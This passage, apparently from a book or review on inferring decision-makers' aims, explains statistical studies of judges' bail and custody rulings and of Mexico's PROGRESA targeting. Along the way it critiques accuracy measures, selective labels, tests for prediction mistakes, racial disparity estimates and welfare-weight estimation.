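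Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, asked whether magistrates with this much discretion still follow simple rules. They used 22,361 cases that 21 magistrates decided between 2020 and early 2025. The magistrates granted personal bonds in only 17.5 percent of these cases. For each magistrate, the team fitted decision trees, which are short series of yes-or-no questions about factors such as the defendant's age, charge, warrants and criminal history. They limited each tree to at most five questions about any one defendant.

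Several trees often fit a magistrate's record about equally well, so the team collected every tree that scored within 1 percent of the best one. Judge 1 had 1,188 such trees. One good tree for Judge 17 uses the defendant's age, while another omits age and uses whether the defendant has a medical condition. The record is therefore not enough to identify even the decision rule, which is assumed to be known in the theorems.

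The best tree matched between about 60 and 99 percent of rulings, depending on the magistrate. The team then set aside every ruling that none of a magistrate's good trees predicted. These made up about 18 percent of all rulings, and up to a third for some magistrates. New trees fitted to the remaining cases matched at least 85 percent of them for 17 of the 21 magistrates.

That last figure makes the magistrates' decisions look simpler than they are. The team had first removed the rulings that trees of the same kind got wrong, which left 82 percent of the total, and 85 percent of that is only about 70 percent of all rulings. The team also does not describe any test on cases held back from the fitting. Because magistrates refuse most personal bonds, a rule that refused everyone would match 82.5 percent of the full record. *Balanced accuracy* is a better measure. It averages the share of grants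 and the share of refusals that a tree gets right, so refusing everyone scores 50 percent. On the reduced set of cases, Judge 4's tree scored 93 percent by this measure and Judge 2's scored 75 percent. Most of these magistrates seem to follow patterns that a short formula can partly reproduce, though less fully than the 85 percent suggests.

The team also read the paperwork for 100 of the rulings that no tree predicted. In every one they found an error on the form, a criminal record from another county, or a detail of the case that the database lacked. One defendant had missed court because he was in custody elsewhere, and the magistrate released him. This is good evidence that some apparent inconsistency comes from poor records. But hearings are full of details that no database holds, and the team would need to read a similar sample of correctly predicted cases to show that such details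 made these 100 different.

### Similar defendants, different magistrates

The defendant's age helped to predict the rulings of all 21 magistrates, and the number of earlier warrants helped for 19. Whether the defendant was African American was among the more useful variables for 12. Beyond the first few, the useful variables differed from one magistrate to another. Decision trees fitted to one magistrate's rulings usually predicted the others' badly. The trees for Judge 16, for example, were wrong in about 6 percent of that judge's cases and far more often in those of Judges 1 and 8. For defendants aged 24 or under, the trees for Judges 4 and 9 gave opposite predictions 94 percent of the time.

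Because only one magistrate decides each hearing, Manchanda and colleagues compared rulings on similar cases. They took a case, found a close match before the same magistrate and another before a different one, and repeated this about a thousand times for each pair of magistrates. A magistrate ruled the same way on two similar cases 76 percent of the time, while two different magistrates did so about 55 percent of the time, a rate the team calls close to random guessing.

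Whether 55 percent is close to random depends on the sample. If it contains equal numbers of grants and refusals, guessing produces 50 percent agreement. In the ordinary caseload, two magistrates who each refused 82.5 percent of defendants at random would agree about 71 percent of the time. The gap between 76 and 55 percent is more informative, although dropping the unpredicted rulings probably widened it, because those rulings broke with each magistrate's own pattern. The magistrates' caseloads also differed somewhat. A program given only the facts of a case could identify the magistrate with a balanced accuracy of 12.7 percent, compared with 4.8 percent by chance. Some of the disagreement may therefore reflect differences between defendants that the matching missed.

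In *The Judge Variable*, Zambrano (2025) tested the same idea on held-back cases, using French appeal court rulings on where children should live after their parents separate. French law lists things the judge may consider, such as the child's wishes and each parent's capacities, but gives them no weights. The data cover 18,937 rulings from 10,306 cases, with one ruling per child. About 67 percent of the children went to live with their mother, 22 percent with their father, and the rest split their time between both parents. Since 2019, French law has forbidden reusing judges' names to analyse or predict their decisions, so Zambrano replaced the names with dictionary words.

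Zambrano trained a separate model for each of 13 judges, who had between 308 and 824 rulings each, and a pooled model on the other judges' rulings. The results are F1 scores, averaged over the three outcomes so that a model can't score well by always choosing the mother. For each outcome, F1 combines the share of the model's predictions of that outcome that are correct with the share of actual instances it finds. The best single-judge model, for the judge called Orillon, scored 92.85 percent, and the pooled model's best score was 82.63 percent.

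Those two numbers come from different test sets, and Orillon's had only 63 rulings, three of which the model got wrong. When Zambrano changed the balance of outcomes in the training data, the same kind of model scored 86.54 percent on Orillon's rulings, and the pooled model scored 88.59 percent.

The comparisons across all 13 judges are more reliable. Zambrano tried three learning methods, and the judge's own model beat the pooled one on that judge's rulings in 31 of 39 comparisons. With the method that favoured single-judge models most consistently, they averaged about 85 percent and the pooled model 79. Part of this advantage could come from siblings. Courts usually keep siblings together, so a judge's own model could predict one child's ruling from a sibling's ruling in its training data. The pooled model could not do this because it trained on other judges' families. Even if siblings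 explain none of it, the gap of about six points suggests that these judges decide in mostly similar ways.

### Patterns in photographs and in votes

Both studies began with a list of facts that someone had chosen. Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan, in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation* (2024), looked for influences that nobody had thought to list. They trained a neural network to predict from mug shots alone which defendants in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, a judge would jail. Defendants in the quarter with the highest predicted risk were about 20 percentage points more likely to be jailed than those in the lowest quarter. The gap in jailing rates between people arrested for violent and non-violent crimes was about 5 points.

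To find out which features of a face affected the network's prediction, Ludwig and Mullainathan used a second network to generate realistic artificial faces and altered each face gradually so that its predicted chance of jail rose or fell. They showed people pairs of these faces and asked what differed. The most common answer was that one face looked better groomed. They then repeated the process while holding grooming constant, and people described one face as heavier or fuller. Other people rated the real mug shots for both features. Defendants who looked well groomed or full-faced were less likely to go to jail, and age, race and the charge did not account for this.

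The ratings turn an opaque prediction into a testable claim, but they don't establish that judges favour tidy people. A defendant who looks unkempt in a mug shot may be homeless or ill, and the judge may have learned that at the hearing. To separate these explanations, a researcher could show judges the same file with differently groomed versions of one face.

Political scientists compress judges' records even further, often to a single number. The best-known version for the US Supreme Court is the model that Andrew Martin and Kevin Quinn published in 2002. It gives each justice j a position θ on a line and each case k two numbers, α and β. The probability that the justice votes to reverse the lower court is

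Φ(α_k + β_k × θ_j),

where Φ converts any number into a probability, with 0 becoming one half. In a case with α = 0 and β = 1, a justice at +1 votes to reverse 84 percent of the time and a justice at −1 does so 16 percent of the time. The computer looks for positions and case numbers that make the actual votes likely, and it lets each justice's position drift from one term to the next.

The method works without anyone classifying cases as liberal or conservative. It places justices close together if they tend to vote together in divided cases, while unanimous cases provide almost no information about their relative positions. Flipping the sign of every θ and β leaves every probability unchanged, so the analyst has to decide which end of the line to call liberal.

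The scale therefore summarises agreement without explaining it. Suppose one justice wants long prison sentences and another believes courts should defer to legislatures. As long as legislatures pass harsh sentencing laws, both justices vote to uphold them and share a position on the scale. If a legislature then passes a lenient law and someone challenges it, the deferential justice votes to uphold it, but the justice who wants long sentences may not. Someone who had assumed from their shared position that both justices wanted long sentences would predict the deferential justice's vote wrongly.

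### From a formula to a motive

In Harris County, the decision trees for some magistrates predict personal bonds for people whom immigration authorities have asked the jail to hold. The magistrates' notes suggested that they saw little need for a secured bond because they expected the immigration authorities to deal with the defendant. Similarly, they sometimes granted personal bonds to people with pending felony charges because the felony case would deal with any new offence. The trees reflected real regularities in the decisions but not the reasons for them, so an analyst who read them as a list of preferences would conclude that the magistrates sympathise with immigrants facing deportation.

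In the French models, the parents' requests and the child's wishes mattered most for prediction, and removing them cut some models' scores from 81 to 51 percent. Removing the facts about abuse, neglect, addiction and parental fitness barely changed the scores. This doesn't show that French judges don't care about abuse. They are not allowed to go beyond what the parties ask for, and a father with a history of violence may not ask for the child to live with him. In that case, his request already gives the model much of the information that the abuse would have added. Abuse by the father also appeared in only 6.9 percent of rulings, so it could decide nearly every case where it arose and still add little to the average score. Finally, a language model extracted these facts from the judgments. Zambrano checked the outcomes it extracted against 500 hand-labelled rulings but did not check the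 facts.

Missing facts can also make a recorded fact look more important than it is. Two Harris County defendants faced the same class of family assault charge. One had threatened a woman and slammed a car door on her ankle, and the magistrate granted him a personal bond. The other had repeatedly punched his wife and hit their three-month-old child, and the magistrate refused him one. The database records the same offence for both. If severe assaults were more common among older defendants, some of the effect of severity could appear in a decision tree as an effect of age. The same caution applies to race, which helped to predict the decisions of 12 magistrates. Those magistrates may have treated African American defendants differently because of their race, which the law forbids. Race may also have been correlated with something the magistrates knew but the database didn't record. The rank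 of race in a model doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

Even with a complete and correct file, one formula could serve several aims, as expected from the non-uniqueness proof. If a magistrate refuses personal bonds to everyone aged 24 or under, the tree would be the same whether the magistrate believes young defendants miss court more often, thinks a few nights in jail will teach them a lesson, or worries about the headlines if one of them commits a serious crime.

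### Predictability as a sign of indifference

The economist Daniel Chen (2018), in *Judicial analytics and the great transformation of American Law*, proposes using the predictability of judges' rulings to learn something about their preferences. He separates facts that ought to affect a ruling from facts that ought not to, such as the time of day. If an analyst can predict a ruling before seeing the facts of the case, he argues, one might worry that the judge is making snap or predetermined judgments, or is indifferent. A judge with only a weak preference for the legally best outcome gives up little by departing from it, so irrelevant factors have more influence. Chen calls differences in how accurately a model predicts different judges "difference in indifference".

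Chen's examples come largely from his own work with colleagues. In about 106,000 US asylum decisions, judges were 1 to 2 percentage points less likely to grant asylum if they had granted the previous claim. They were 3.7 points more likely to grant it after an NFL win than after a loss, but this effect almost vanished when the applicant had a lawyer. Chen's account fits the football result quite well, since a lawyer makes it more awkward to ignore the merits, though a lawyer may also just make the merits clearer.

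A large effect of football results on a judge's asylum decisions can mean that the judge cares less about the merits or that the judge's cases are closer. Suppose the strength of claims is spread evenly from −10 to 10, and a judge grants a claim when c × strength + mood is above zero. Here c is how much the judge cares about the merits, and mood is +1 after a football win and −1 after a loss. If c = 1, the football result determines the outcome of claims with strengths between −1 and 1, which are a tenth of the total. If c = 0.5, it determines the outcome of claims between −2 and 2, or a fifth. But it also determines the outcome of a fifth of the claims for a judge with c = 1 whose claims range only from −5 to 5. Random assignment of cases would help to rule out the possibility that the judge's cases are closer.

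Chen discusses another explanation for the effect of the previous decision, the gambler's fallacy. People tend to expect random sequences to alternate more than they do, so a judge may doubt a strong claim because it follows another strong one. A judge can hold this mistaken belief while caring a great deal about the merits.

Very high predictability is even more ambiguous about a judge's motives. Zambrano describes a 2025 study by Barale, Rovatsos and Bhuta in which a model of asylum decisions improved from 89.8 to 93.8 percent when they included only six judges, three who granted asylum very often and three who rarely or never did. A judge who refuses every claim can be predicted perfectly from their name alone, but may be either indifferent to the applicants or determined to keep them out.

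### What a prediction can tell the judge

Some people hope that judges will use such models to check what their colleagues would do. Bex and Prakken (2021), in *On the relevance of algorithmic decision predictors for judicial decision making*, argue that a model's accuracy can't tell a judge this about the case at hand. They distinguish models that use legally relevant factors from models that use background details, such as the date or the lower court, and from models that use the text of the case. A background-detail model of the US Supreme Court got about 70 percent of decisions right but could offer no legal reason for any of them. (Zambrano notes that always guessing that the party bringing the appeal will win gets nearly 68 percent.)

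Suppose a model predicts refusal, and 80 percent of its predictions of refusal in past tests were correct. That frequency carries over to future cases only if judges keep deciding on the same grounds, the mix of cases stays the same, and the model was right for reasons that still hold. Even then, it isn't the probability of refusal in this case, because the judge has information about the defendant beyond the model's prediction. Bex and Prakken compare this to an urn with 80 red balls and 20 blue ones. Someone who knows only the proportions should expect to draw red, but someone who also knows that the red balls went in first and that nobody shook the urn should expect the ball on top to be blue.

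The Harris County defendant who missed court because he was in custody elsewhere was a blue ball of this kind. His magistrate had no reason to defer to a prediction that ignored the explanation. One could measure the model's accuracy on narrower groups of cases, but the groups soon become too small, and Judge 2's tree already had fewer than 20 cases at each of its endpoints. A model can also give a probability for the individual case, but Bex and Prakken point out that it can assign a high probability to a wrong prediction. They conclude that a prediction helps a judge only if it comes with a legal justification, and that the justification is then what matters.

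Their argument is about deciding a single case, and it doesn't rule out using the same models to review many. A magistrate who learns that defendants under 25 fare much worse in her courtroom than in the one next door can ask herself why without having to defer to any prediction, and she may be the only person who can find out.

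## Natural experiments that separate a judge's beliefs from a judge's aims

The models of individual judges use only the facts of each case and the ruling. Economists who study bail in New York City also use outcomes, because the city's records show whether released defendants came back to court. These outcomes can reveal something about a judge's beliefs. If a judge releases a group of defendants who miss court half the time, and jails another group who would nearly all have come back, a general taste for leniency or severity can't explain both choices.

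*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) uses records of 1,460,462 arrests in New York City between November 2008 and November 2013. Judges had to decide on pretrial release in 758,027 of these cases. In most of the others, the police had issued a ticket with a court date or the court had dealt with the case at the first hearing. The records include an anonymous code for each judge, so researchers can compare judges. State law required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would fail to appear, whereas judges in most of the country also consider the risk of new crimes. Researchers therefore know which outcome judges were supposed to prevent, but not how many needless detentions judges would accept to prevent one missed appearance.

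Chance largely determines which judge hears a case. According to Ashesh Rambachan's *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (2021), judges work shifts on a rotating calendar in five county courthouses, and lawyers have little influence over which judge they get. Judges who work in the same courtroom, shift, weekday, month and year should therefore see similar defendants. Rambachan checked whether lenient judges drew defendants with different characteristics and found only small differences. A joint test showed no sign of non-random assignment in the whole sample or in any subgroup except young Black defendants.

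### The outcomes nobody saw

Judges released 73.6 percent of these defendants, and 15.2 percent of those released missed court. Nobody knows how many of the other 26.4 percent would have missed court if released. This selective labels problem is worse than ordinary missing data because the decisions the analyst wants to assess determine which outcomes are missing.

One way to fill the gaps is to assume that jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with the same age, charge and record. Kleinberg and colleagues give an example of how this can go wrong. Suppose judges can see gang tattoos, which predict trouble but aren't in the database, and they jail every young defendant who has one. None of the young defendants they release has a tattoo, so the analyst would assign the tattooed defendants the same low risk as those without tattoos.

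The analyst has to guess what a person would have done only when a proposed rule would release someone whom the judge jailed. If the rule would jail someone whom the judge released, the analyst can look up what that person did and see what the rule would have prevented.

Comparing a strict judge with a lenient one narrows the estimate of how many jailed defendants would have missed court if released. Suppose two judges each hear 100 similar defendants. The lenient judge releases 90, and 18 of them miss court. If the judge had released the other ten too, between 18 and 28 of the 100 would have missed court. Because defendants were assigned to judges at random, roughly the same range applies to the strict judge's 100. The strict judge releases 70, and 12 of them miss court, so between 6 and 16 of the 30 in jail (20 to 53 percent) would have missed court if released. Without the lenient judge,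 the range would have been 0 to 100 percent.

In New York, the most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9 percent of defendants and the strictest fifth released about 61 percent. This variation is large enough to be useful, but even the lenient judges leave about a sixth of outcomes unseen. Statisticians are still working on how to handle these missing outcomes. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes new methods by Ben-Michael and colleagues that improve on the rules of thumb evaluators currently use. Ben-Michael and colleagues demonstrate the methods on a criminal justice case.

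### Comparing judges with a forecast

Kleinberg and colleagues trained an algorithm to predict missed court dates from the defendant's age, current charge and criminal history. It used gradient-boosted trees, which add together many short decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the earlier ones. Its predictions were only moderately accurate. Given one released defendant who missed court and one who didn't, it ranked the one who missed court as riskier about 71 percent of the time.

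Even so, it identified some very risky people whom judges had released. Judges released 48.5 percent of the defendants in the riskiest 1 percent, and 56.3 percent of those released missed court. The judges may have mistakenly believed that these defendants were less risky. Or they may have seen the risk and released them anyway because their objectives included avoiding the harm of jail, which they thought was so great that a 56 percent risk was acceptable.

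The random assignment of judges helps to show whether they differ in who they think is risky or in how much risk they will accept. If they differed only in how much risk they would accept, a stricter judge would jail everyone a lenient judge jails, plus the riskiest of the rest. Compared with the most lenient fifth of judges, the second most lenient fifth could have made all their extra detentions from the riskiest 12 percent of defendants, but only about a third came from that group.

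By the standard of New York law, the second group was strict in an inefficient way. Compared with the most lenient judges, it jailed an extra 6.6 percent of defendants and had 9.9 percent fewer missed appearances. Jailing an extra 2.8 percent, in order of predicted risk, would have achieved the same reduction. This comparison only adds detentions to the lenient judges' decisions, so it doesn't require guessing how jailed defendants would have behaved if released.

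It does assume that lenient judges aren't unusually good at spotting risks that aren't recorded in the data. To check this, the team trained a model on defendants released by the most lenient judges, then applied it to those released by stricter judges. If the lenient judges were especially perceptive, the model would have predicted too few missed appearances for the stricter judges' defendants, but its predictions were about right.

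The best-known figures come from a more ambitious simulation, in which the algorithm decides every case. The journal version, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), reports that the algorithm could reduce missed appearances by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9 percent without more missed appearances. (The paper often uses "crime" to mean a missed appearance in the New York data.) This simulation does require guesses about whether jailed defendants would have missed court. Under the most pessimistic guess, that everyone the most lenient judges jailed would have done so, 58 percent of the first gain and 44 percent of the second remained. The simulation also assumes that judges would follow every recommendation, so the figures are estimates of what is possible, not forecasts.

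The team also trained a second model to predict the judge's ruling instead of the defendant's behaviour. They then released defendants in order of their predicted chance of release. This "predicted judge" did much better than the real judges at their lawful objective, preventing missed appearances, even though it only imitated their rulings and stored no objective.

Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that when judges depart from their usual pattern, they are mostly responding to noise. In Harris County, every unexpected ruling that researchers looked into had an error on the form or a detail missing from the database. Both findings can be true, because a detail can explain a ruling without making it a better prediction. Their New York result also concerns the average effect of departures, so some may still have been well founded.

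### Aims that the algorithm does not score

An algorithm that prevents more missed appearances than a judge may still do worse by the judge's own standards, because the judge may care about other things. Kleinberg and colleagues call this *omitted payoff bias*, and they tried to deal with it by measuring some of those other things.

Judges may worry about new crimes, even though New York law told them not to. An algorithm that released the same share of defendants as the judges, but chose them by their predicted risk of missing court, would have cut re-arrests by 11.1 percent and re-arrests for murder, rape or robbery by 13.3 percent, although it wasn't trained to predict either. An algorithm trained to predict those violent crimes could have cut them by 57.3 percent and still had fewer missed court appearances than the judges.

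Judges may also care about racial equity. Members of racial and ethnic minorities made up 88.9 percent of the people judges jailed and 90.1 percent of those the main algorithm would have jailed. The team reports that an adjusted version of the algorithm could reduce missed appearances, jailing and racial disparities at the same time.

These are arguments from dominance. If the algorithm does better on every aim a judge might have, the analyst doesn't need to know how the judge weighs them. But this reasoning only works for aims that someone has measured. A judge who releases a mother to keep her children out of care accepts a higher risk of a missed appearance for a benefit that these comparisons don't include.

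Kleinberg and colleagues chose to study bail partly because they think judges setting bail have few aims that the model leaves out, and they warn against treating sentencing the same way. A model might predict reoffending better than a judge does, but sentences also depend on deterrence, retribution and remorse, which the data do not measure.

Rambachan points out that their comparison requires further assumptions because it pools the decisions of many judges. It supports conclusions about mistaken beliefs only if all judges have the same preferences, those preferences don't depend on who the defendant is, and all judges have equally good private information. Rambachan's own method assesses each judge separately and relaxes all three assumptions.

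### What a consistent judge must do

Rambachan starts from the earlier threshold rule, under which a judge detains whenever the risk p exceeds t = d / (d + m), a threshold set by the costs of the two kinds of mistake. The method then makes three assumptions:

- The judge may have any amount of private information about a defendant, such as how they behaved in the courtroom.
- The costs, and so the threshold t, may differ between judges and may depend on a short list of recorded facts chosen by the analyst, such as the defendant's race. Everything else can affect the judge's estimate of p but not t.
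- The judge's estimates are right on average for each group of defendants who look the same on paper.

The test is whether any combination of threshold and private information could explain the judge's decisions under these assumptions. If none could, Rambachan says the judge makes *systematic prediction mistakes*.

Take defendants of one race, and suppose that only race can affect t. A consistent judge releases people only if their risk is at most t. In any group of these defendants, the share of those released who miss court therefore can't be more than t. The judge jails people only if their risk is at least t, so the share of those jailed who would have missed court can't be less than t. For any two groups g and h,

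missed-court rate among those released in g ≤ t ≤ highest possible rate among those jailed in h.

The analyst doesn't know t but can check whether the left side is ever greater than the right side, which comes from the comparison with lenient judges. Rambachan proves that a judge has made systematic prediction mistakes, in the sense defined above, exactly when some pair of groups violates the inequality.

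For example, suppose a judge releases some defendants who have often missed court before, and 45 percent of them miss it again. The same judge jails some defendants with clean records, of whom at most 30 percent would have missed court. The threshold would have to be at least 0.45 and at most 0.30, which is impossible. Jailing one defendant from the first group and releasing one from the second would reduce both expected missed appearances and expected needless detentions, which is an improvement for any positive d and m.

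### At least five judges out of twenty-five

Rambachan applied the test to the 25 judges with the most cases, each of whom had heard at least 5,000. Even these judges had too few cases to compare every type of defendant, because reducing each recorded fact to a yes or no still left 134,062 types, with about four cases each across the whole sample. Rambachan instead used a model trained on defendants released by other judges to sort people into ten bands of predicted risk, and compared the bands.

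The test was run with four lists of facts that could affect a judge's preferences. Six of the 25 judges failed when the list was empty, and six failed when it contained only race. Five failed when it contained race and whether the defendant was over 25, and eight failed when it contained race and whether the charge was a felony. These counts are corrected for running many tests at once. Without the correction, 12 to 14 judges would have failed.

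The main finding, that at least 20 percent of judges make systematic prediction mistakes, comes from the lowest of these counts. It is a lower bound for 25 busy judges, not an estimate for every judge in the city. A judge who passes the test may still be making mistakes, since the range of possible outcomes for jailed defendants is often too wide to reveal them. Rambachan and Ludwig (2024) also caution in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* that New York changed its bail rules substantially in 2019, so the results may not apply to judges there now.

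For every judge who failed before the correction, the largest inconsistency involved defendants in the two safest or two riskiest bands. Every judge's decisions were consistent in the six middle bands. Where the data were informative, the judges who failed had underreacted to risk, treating very safe and very risky defendants as more alike than they were.

Rambachan gives a numerical example that shows how much the method reveals about a judge's beliefs. Suppose two groups have true risks of 20 and 80 percent. The odds of missing court are 1 to 4 in the first group and 4 to 1 in the second, a sixteenfold increase. A judge who believes the risks are 33 and 67 percent perceives only a fourfold increase, as does a judge who believes they are 43 and 75 percent. The method can bound how much a judge's perceived odds change between groups, but it can't determine how high the judge thinks the risks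 are overall.

For the same reason, the earlier judge who halves every risk would pass Rambachan's test, since no swap of defendants would improve on that judge's decisions. The test can therefore detect a judge who ranks defendants wrongly, but not one who ranks them correctly and misjudges the general level of risk.

### Preferences that the test rules out

The result also depends on which preferences the analyst allows. Rambachan proves that if every recorded fact can affect t, no judge can fail, provided that the jailed defendants in each group could have been at least as risky as those released. In the earlier example, the judge could have a threshold of 0.45 for people who have often missed court and 0.30 for people with clean records. This preference would be unusual, but a judge might have it if people who often miss court tend to be homeless or ill and would suffer more in jail.

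The four lists leave out many preferences that seem more ordinary, such as more reluctance to jail women or less patience with defendants who have a long criminal record. None of the lists allows a preference that depends on both age and the seriousness of the charge. They also exclude any preference based on something the judge learned only at the hearing.

Rambachan and Ludwig give family circumstances as an example of such information. These could undermine their conclusion if they made a defendant more likely to miss court and also made detention seem worse to the judge. Suppose a judge estimates every risk correctly, but jails lone parents only if their risk is above 0.6 and everyone else if it is above 0.25. Most of the people the judge releases despite earlier missed court dates are lone parents, and 45 percent of them miss court again. The people with clean records whom the judge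 jails have no children, and 30 percent of them would have missed court. This judge would fail the test despite estimating every risk correctly.

A failed test therefore means that the judge makes prediction mistakes or that the analyst's assumption about preferences is wrong, as Rambachan and Ludwig acknowledge. The difference matters to anyone using the result to build a machine, because a machine that applied accurate risk estimates and a single threshold to everyone would jail lone parents whom the judge had deliberately released.

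The finding also depends on what the analyst assumes judges are trying to prevent, even when the judges' decisions are the same. When Rambachan and Ludwig replaced missed appearances with any misconduct, meaning a missed appearance or a new arrest, the share of judges who failed rose from at least 20 percent to at least 64 percent. When they treated missed appearances, non-violent crimes and violent crimes as separate outcomes, the share was again at least 20 percent.

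Rambachan offers several ways to justify a list of allowed preferences. The analyst can follow earlier research, try several lists and report how the result changes, or include only facts that the law allows judges to consider. The last option suits a court that wants to know whether its judges follow the law. But it changes what failing the test means, because a judge who is knowingly lenient toward parents when the law forbids it would be counted as making a prediction mistake.

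Rambachan also simulated replacing the judges who failed with an algorithm. The result depended on how a policymaker would weigh needless detentions against missed appearances. If a needless detention was between 0.3 and 0.8 times as bad as a missed appearance, replacing these judges in every case brought no improvement or made things worse, based on the worst outcome compatible with the data. Replacing them only for the safest and riskiest defendants was at least as good as leaving the decisions to them, whatever the weights. For defendants between these extremes, the judges may have had useful private information and aims close enough to the policymaker's. The journal version, Rambachan (2024), also recommends algorithms only where judges make systematic mistakes. But the simulated policymaker considers only missed appearances and needless detentions, and one who also wanted to keep parents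 out of jail might prefer some of the decisions that the algorithm would change.

### The racial gap in release rates

Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, used the random assignment of New York judges to study why the judges' release rate was 6.8 percentage points higher for white defendants than for Black defendants. Some of this gap could reflect differences in how likely defendants were to miss court or be arrested again, which Arnold and colleagues call misconduct. They wanted to measure the gap between white and Black defendants who would have behaved the same way if released.

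Answering this requires knowing the average risk of misconduct among all defendants of each race, including those who were jailed. No judge releases everyone, so this risk can't be measured directly. Arnold and colleagues estimated it by looking at how misconduct rates changed with judges' release rates and extrapolating to a release rate of 100 percent. For example, if misconduct among released defendants is 26 percent for judges who release 80 percent and 28 percent for those who release 90 percent, extending a straight line gives an average risk of 30 percent.

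Once researchers have each group's average risk, they can calculate how release rates differ between white and Black defendants who would behave the same way if released. Suppose a judge hears 100 white defendants, 20 of whom would commit misconduct if released. The judge releases 74, and 10 of them commit misconduct. The judge has released 10 of the 20 who would commit misconduct (50 percent) and 64 of the 80 who wouldn't (80 percent). The judge also hears 100 Black defendants, 30 of whom would commit misconduct. The judge releases 66, and 12 of them commit misconduct, so the release rates are 12 of 30 (40 percent) and 54 of 70 (77 percent). The overall gap in release rates is 8 percentage points, but the gap is 10 points among defendants who would commit misconduct and about 3 among those who wouldn't. Since a quarter of all 200 defendants would commit misconduct, the first gap gets a weight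 of one quarter and the second three quarters, which gives an average of about 4.6 points.

In the real data, the most conservative estimate of the like-for-like gap was 4.2 of the 6.8 points, or 62 percent. Arnold and colleagues estimate that at least 87 percent of judges treated Black defendants less favourably in this sense. They call this gap *disparate impact*, a term from American discrimination law for a practice that harms a protected group without sufficient justification, intended or not. A judge who never considers race can still have a disparate impact by giving too much weight to something correlated with race, such as past arrests. When Arnold and colleagues compared defendants with similar records and charges, the gap shrank by only 17 percent.

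The estimate depends on choosing the right legal objective, though it doesn't require a model of how judges think. Arnold and colleagues count new arrests as misconduct, while Kleinberg and colleagues say that New York judges were supposed to consider only missed appearances. Arnold and colleagues report that their main finding holds under different definitions of misconduct, so the disagreement matters less here than it did for Rambachan's test.

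To explain the gap, Arnold and colleagues added a model in which judges differ in their preferences and in how well they can assess risk. They found evidence of *statistical discrimination*, where a judge uses race to help predict risk, in a way that is accurate on average. Black defendants had a higher average risk of misconduct, which widened the gap in release rates. The researchers say this higher risk could itself result from heavier policing or from discrimination in housing and jobs. Judges also had less precise information about Black defendants' risk, which narrowed the gap. A likely reason is that a judge who can't distinguish between high-risk and low-risk defendants treats most of them as average, and judges release the average defendant.

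They also found evidence of *racial bias*, meaning that judges applied different standards to white and Black defendants at the margin between release and detention. Suppose a judge detains white defendants whose true risk of missing court is above 0.4 and Black defendants whose true risk is above 0.3. If the judge estimates risk accurately, the judge considers a missed appearance 1.5 times as bad as a needless detention for white defendants and about 2.3 times as bad for Black defendants. But the judge may instead use 1.5 for everyone and believe, because of a false stereotype, that Black defendants with a true risk of 0.3 have a risk of 0.4. Either way, the judge makes the same decisions and defendants behave the same way after release. Arnold and colleagues' design therefore can't tell a biased preference from a false stereotype, though it can distinguish both from accurate statistical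 discrimination. A machine that adopted the judge's aims and used accurate risk estimates would keep the double standard if it came from a biased preference but remove it if it came from a false stereotype.

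## Spending decisions: whose welfare officials' choices favour

Bail records show what released defendants did, but not how much release was worth to them. Some spending programmes do measure what each recipient gains. A government may put one family ahead of another because it expects that family to gain more, or because it cares more about that family. Economists can use the measured gains to separate these two reasons and work out the programme's welfare weights, meaning how much the government values the same gain for different families.

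In an invented example, an agency has one food grant left and gives it to the García family instead of the Rivera family. If the grant would provide six extra meals a week for the Garcías and three for the Riveras, an agency that counts every meal equally would choose the Garcías. If the gains are the other way round, the agency must count a meal for the Garcías as worth more than two for the Riveras. In general, the choice implies that

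w(García) × gain(García) > w(Rivera) × gain(Rivera),

where w is the welfare weight. When the Garcías gain six meals and the Riveras three, this requires only that the Garcías' weight is more than half the Riveras'. The agency could favour the Riveras and still choose the Garcías.

More choices narrow the range. Suppose the Garcías live in a village and the Riveras in a town, and the agency's weights depend only on whether a family lives in a village or a town. If the agency also ranks a town family that would gain five meals above a village family that would gain four, the village weight must be less than 1.25 times the town weight. Together, the two choices put the village weight between 0.5 and 1.25 times the town weight.

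Inferring an agency's aims this way goes back to the 1970s. McFadden (1975), in *The Revealed Preferences of a Government Bureaucracy*, developed a method for finding a criterion that an organisation behaves "as if" it were following. A second article with the same title (McFadden, 1976) applied the method to the California Division of Highways' choices between possible freeway routes. McFadden tested whether political influence affected the Division's choices, what form of cost-benefit calculation fitted them, and how the Division implicitly valued indirect benefits and costs. For example, if an agency repeatedly picks longer routes to avoid demolishing homes, the extra construction cost implies a price per home.

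### Mexico's poverty score

In *What Do Policies Value?*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) apply the same reasoning to people instead of roads. They study PROGRESA, a programme the Mexican government launched in 1997 to give cash to poor households. Transfers averaged 197 pesos a month, or about 20 dollars. Families had to keep up school attendance or doctor's visits, and about 99 percent of enrolled households did. Within each poor community, a score based on household characteristics determined which households were eligible.

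The government introduced the programme in stages and chose at random which villages would go first. Of the 506 villages in the evaluation, 320 joined in the summer of 1998 and 186 in 2000, so researchers could measure the effects of the money by comparing the two groups. On average, the money raised consumption by about 16 percent and reduced sickness by about a sixth of a day per young child, but had almost no effect on missed school days. Some households gained much more than others, and indigenous households had especially large gains in consumption.

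Björkegren and colleagues first estimated how these gains varied with household characteristics and used the results to predict the gains of 7,767 households. They then modelled the value that the policy implicitly placed on giving a household the transfer as

V = w × (a + b₁ × gain in consumption + b₂ × change in sick days + b₃ × change in missed school days).

The term w is the household's welfare weight, and each b is the weight on an outcome. The constant a is the value of giving a household the money regardless of the outcomes, and is set to 1 as the unit of measurement. The model treats the ranking as a series of noisy choices. The household with the highest V is most likely to come first, the one with the highest V among the rest is most likely to come second, and so on. The estimated weights are the ones that make the real ranking most likely.

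This method would not work if the welfare weights could depend on every characteristic that affects the gains. The analyst could then set every b to zero and explain the whole ranking by saying that the policy favoured whoever ranked highest. Rambachan's test of bail judges had the same problem, because no judge could fail it if every recorded fact could affect the judge's threshold. Björkegren and colleagues therefore let the weights depend only on income, household size, and the age, schooling and indigenous status of the household's head. They assume that finer details, such as the number of women aged 20 to 34, affect a household's gains but not its welfare weight.

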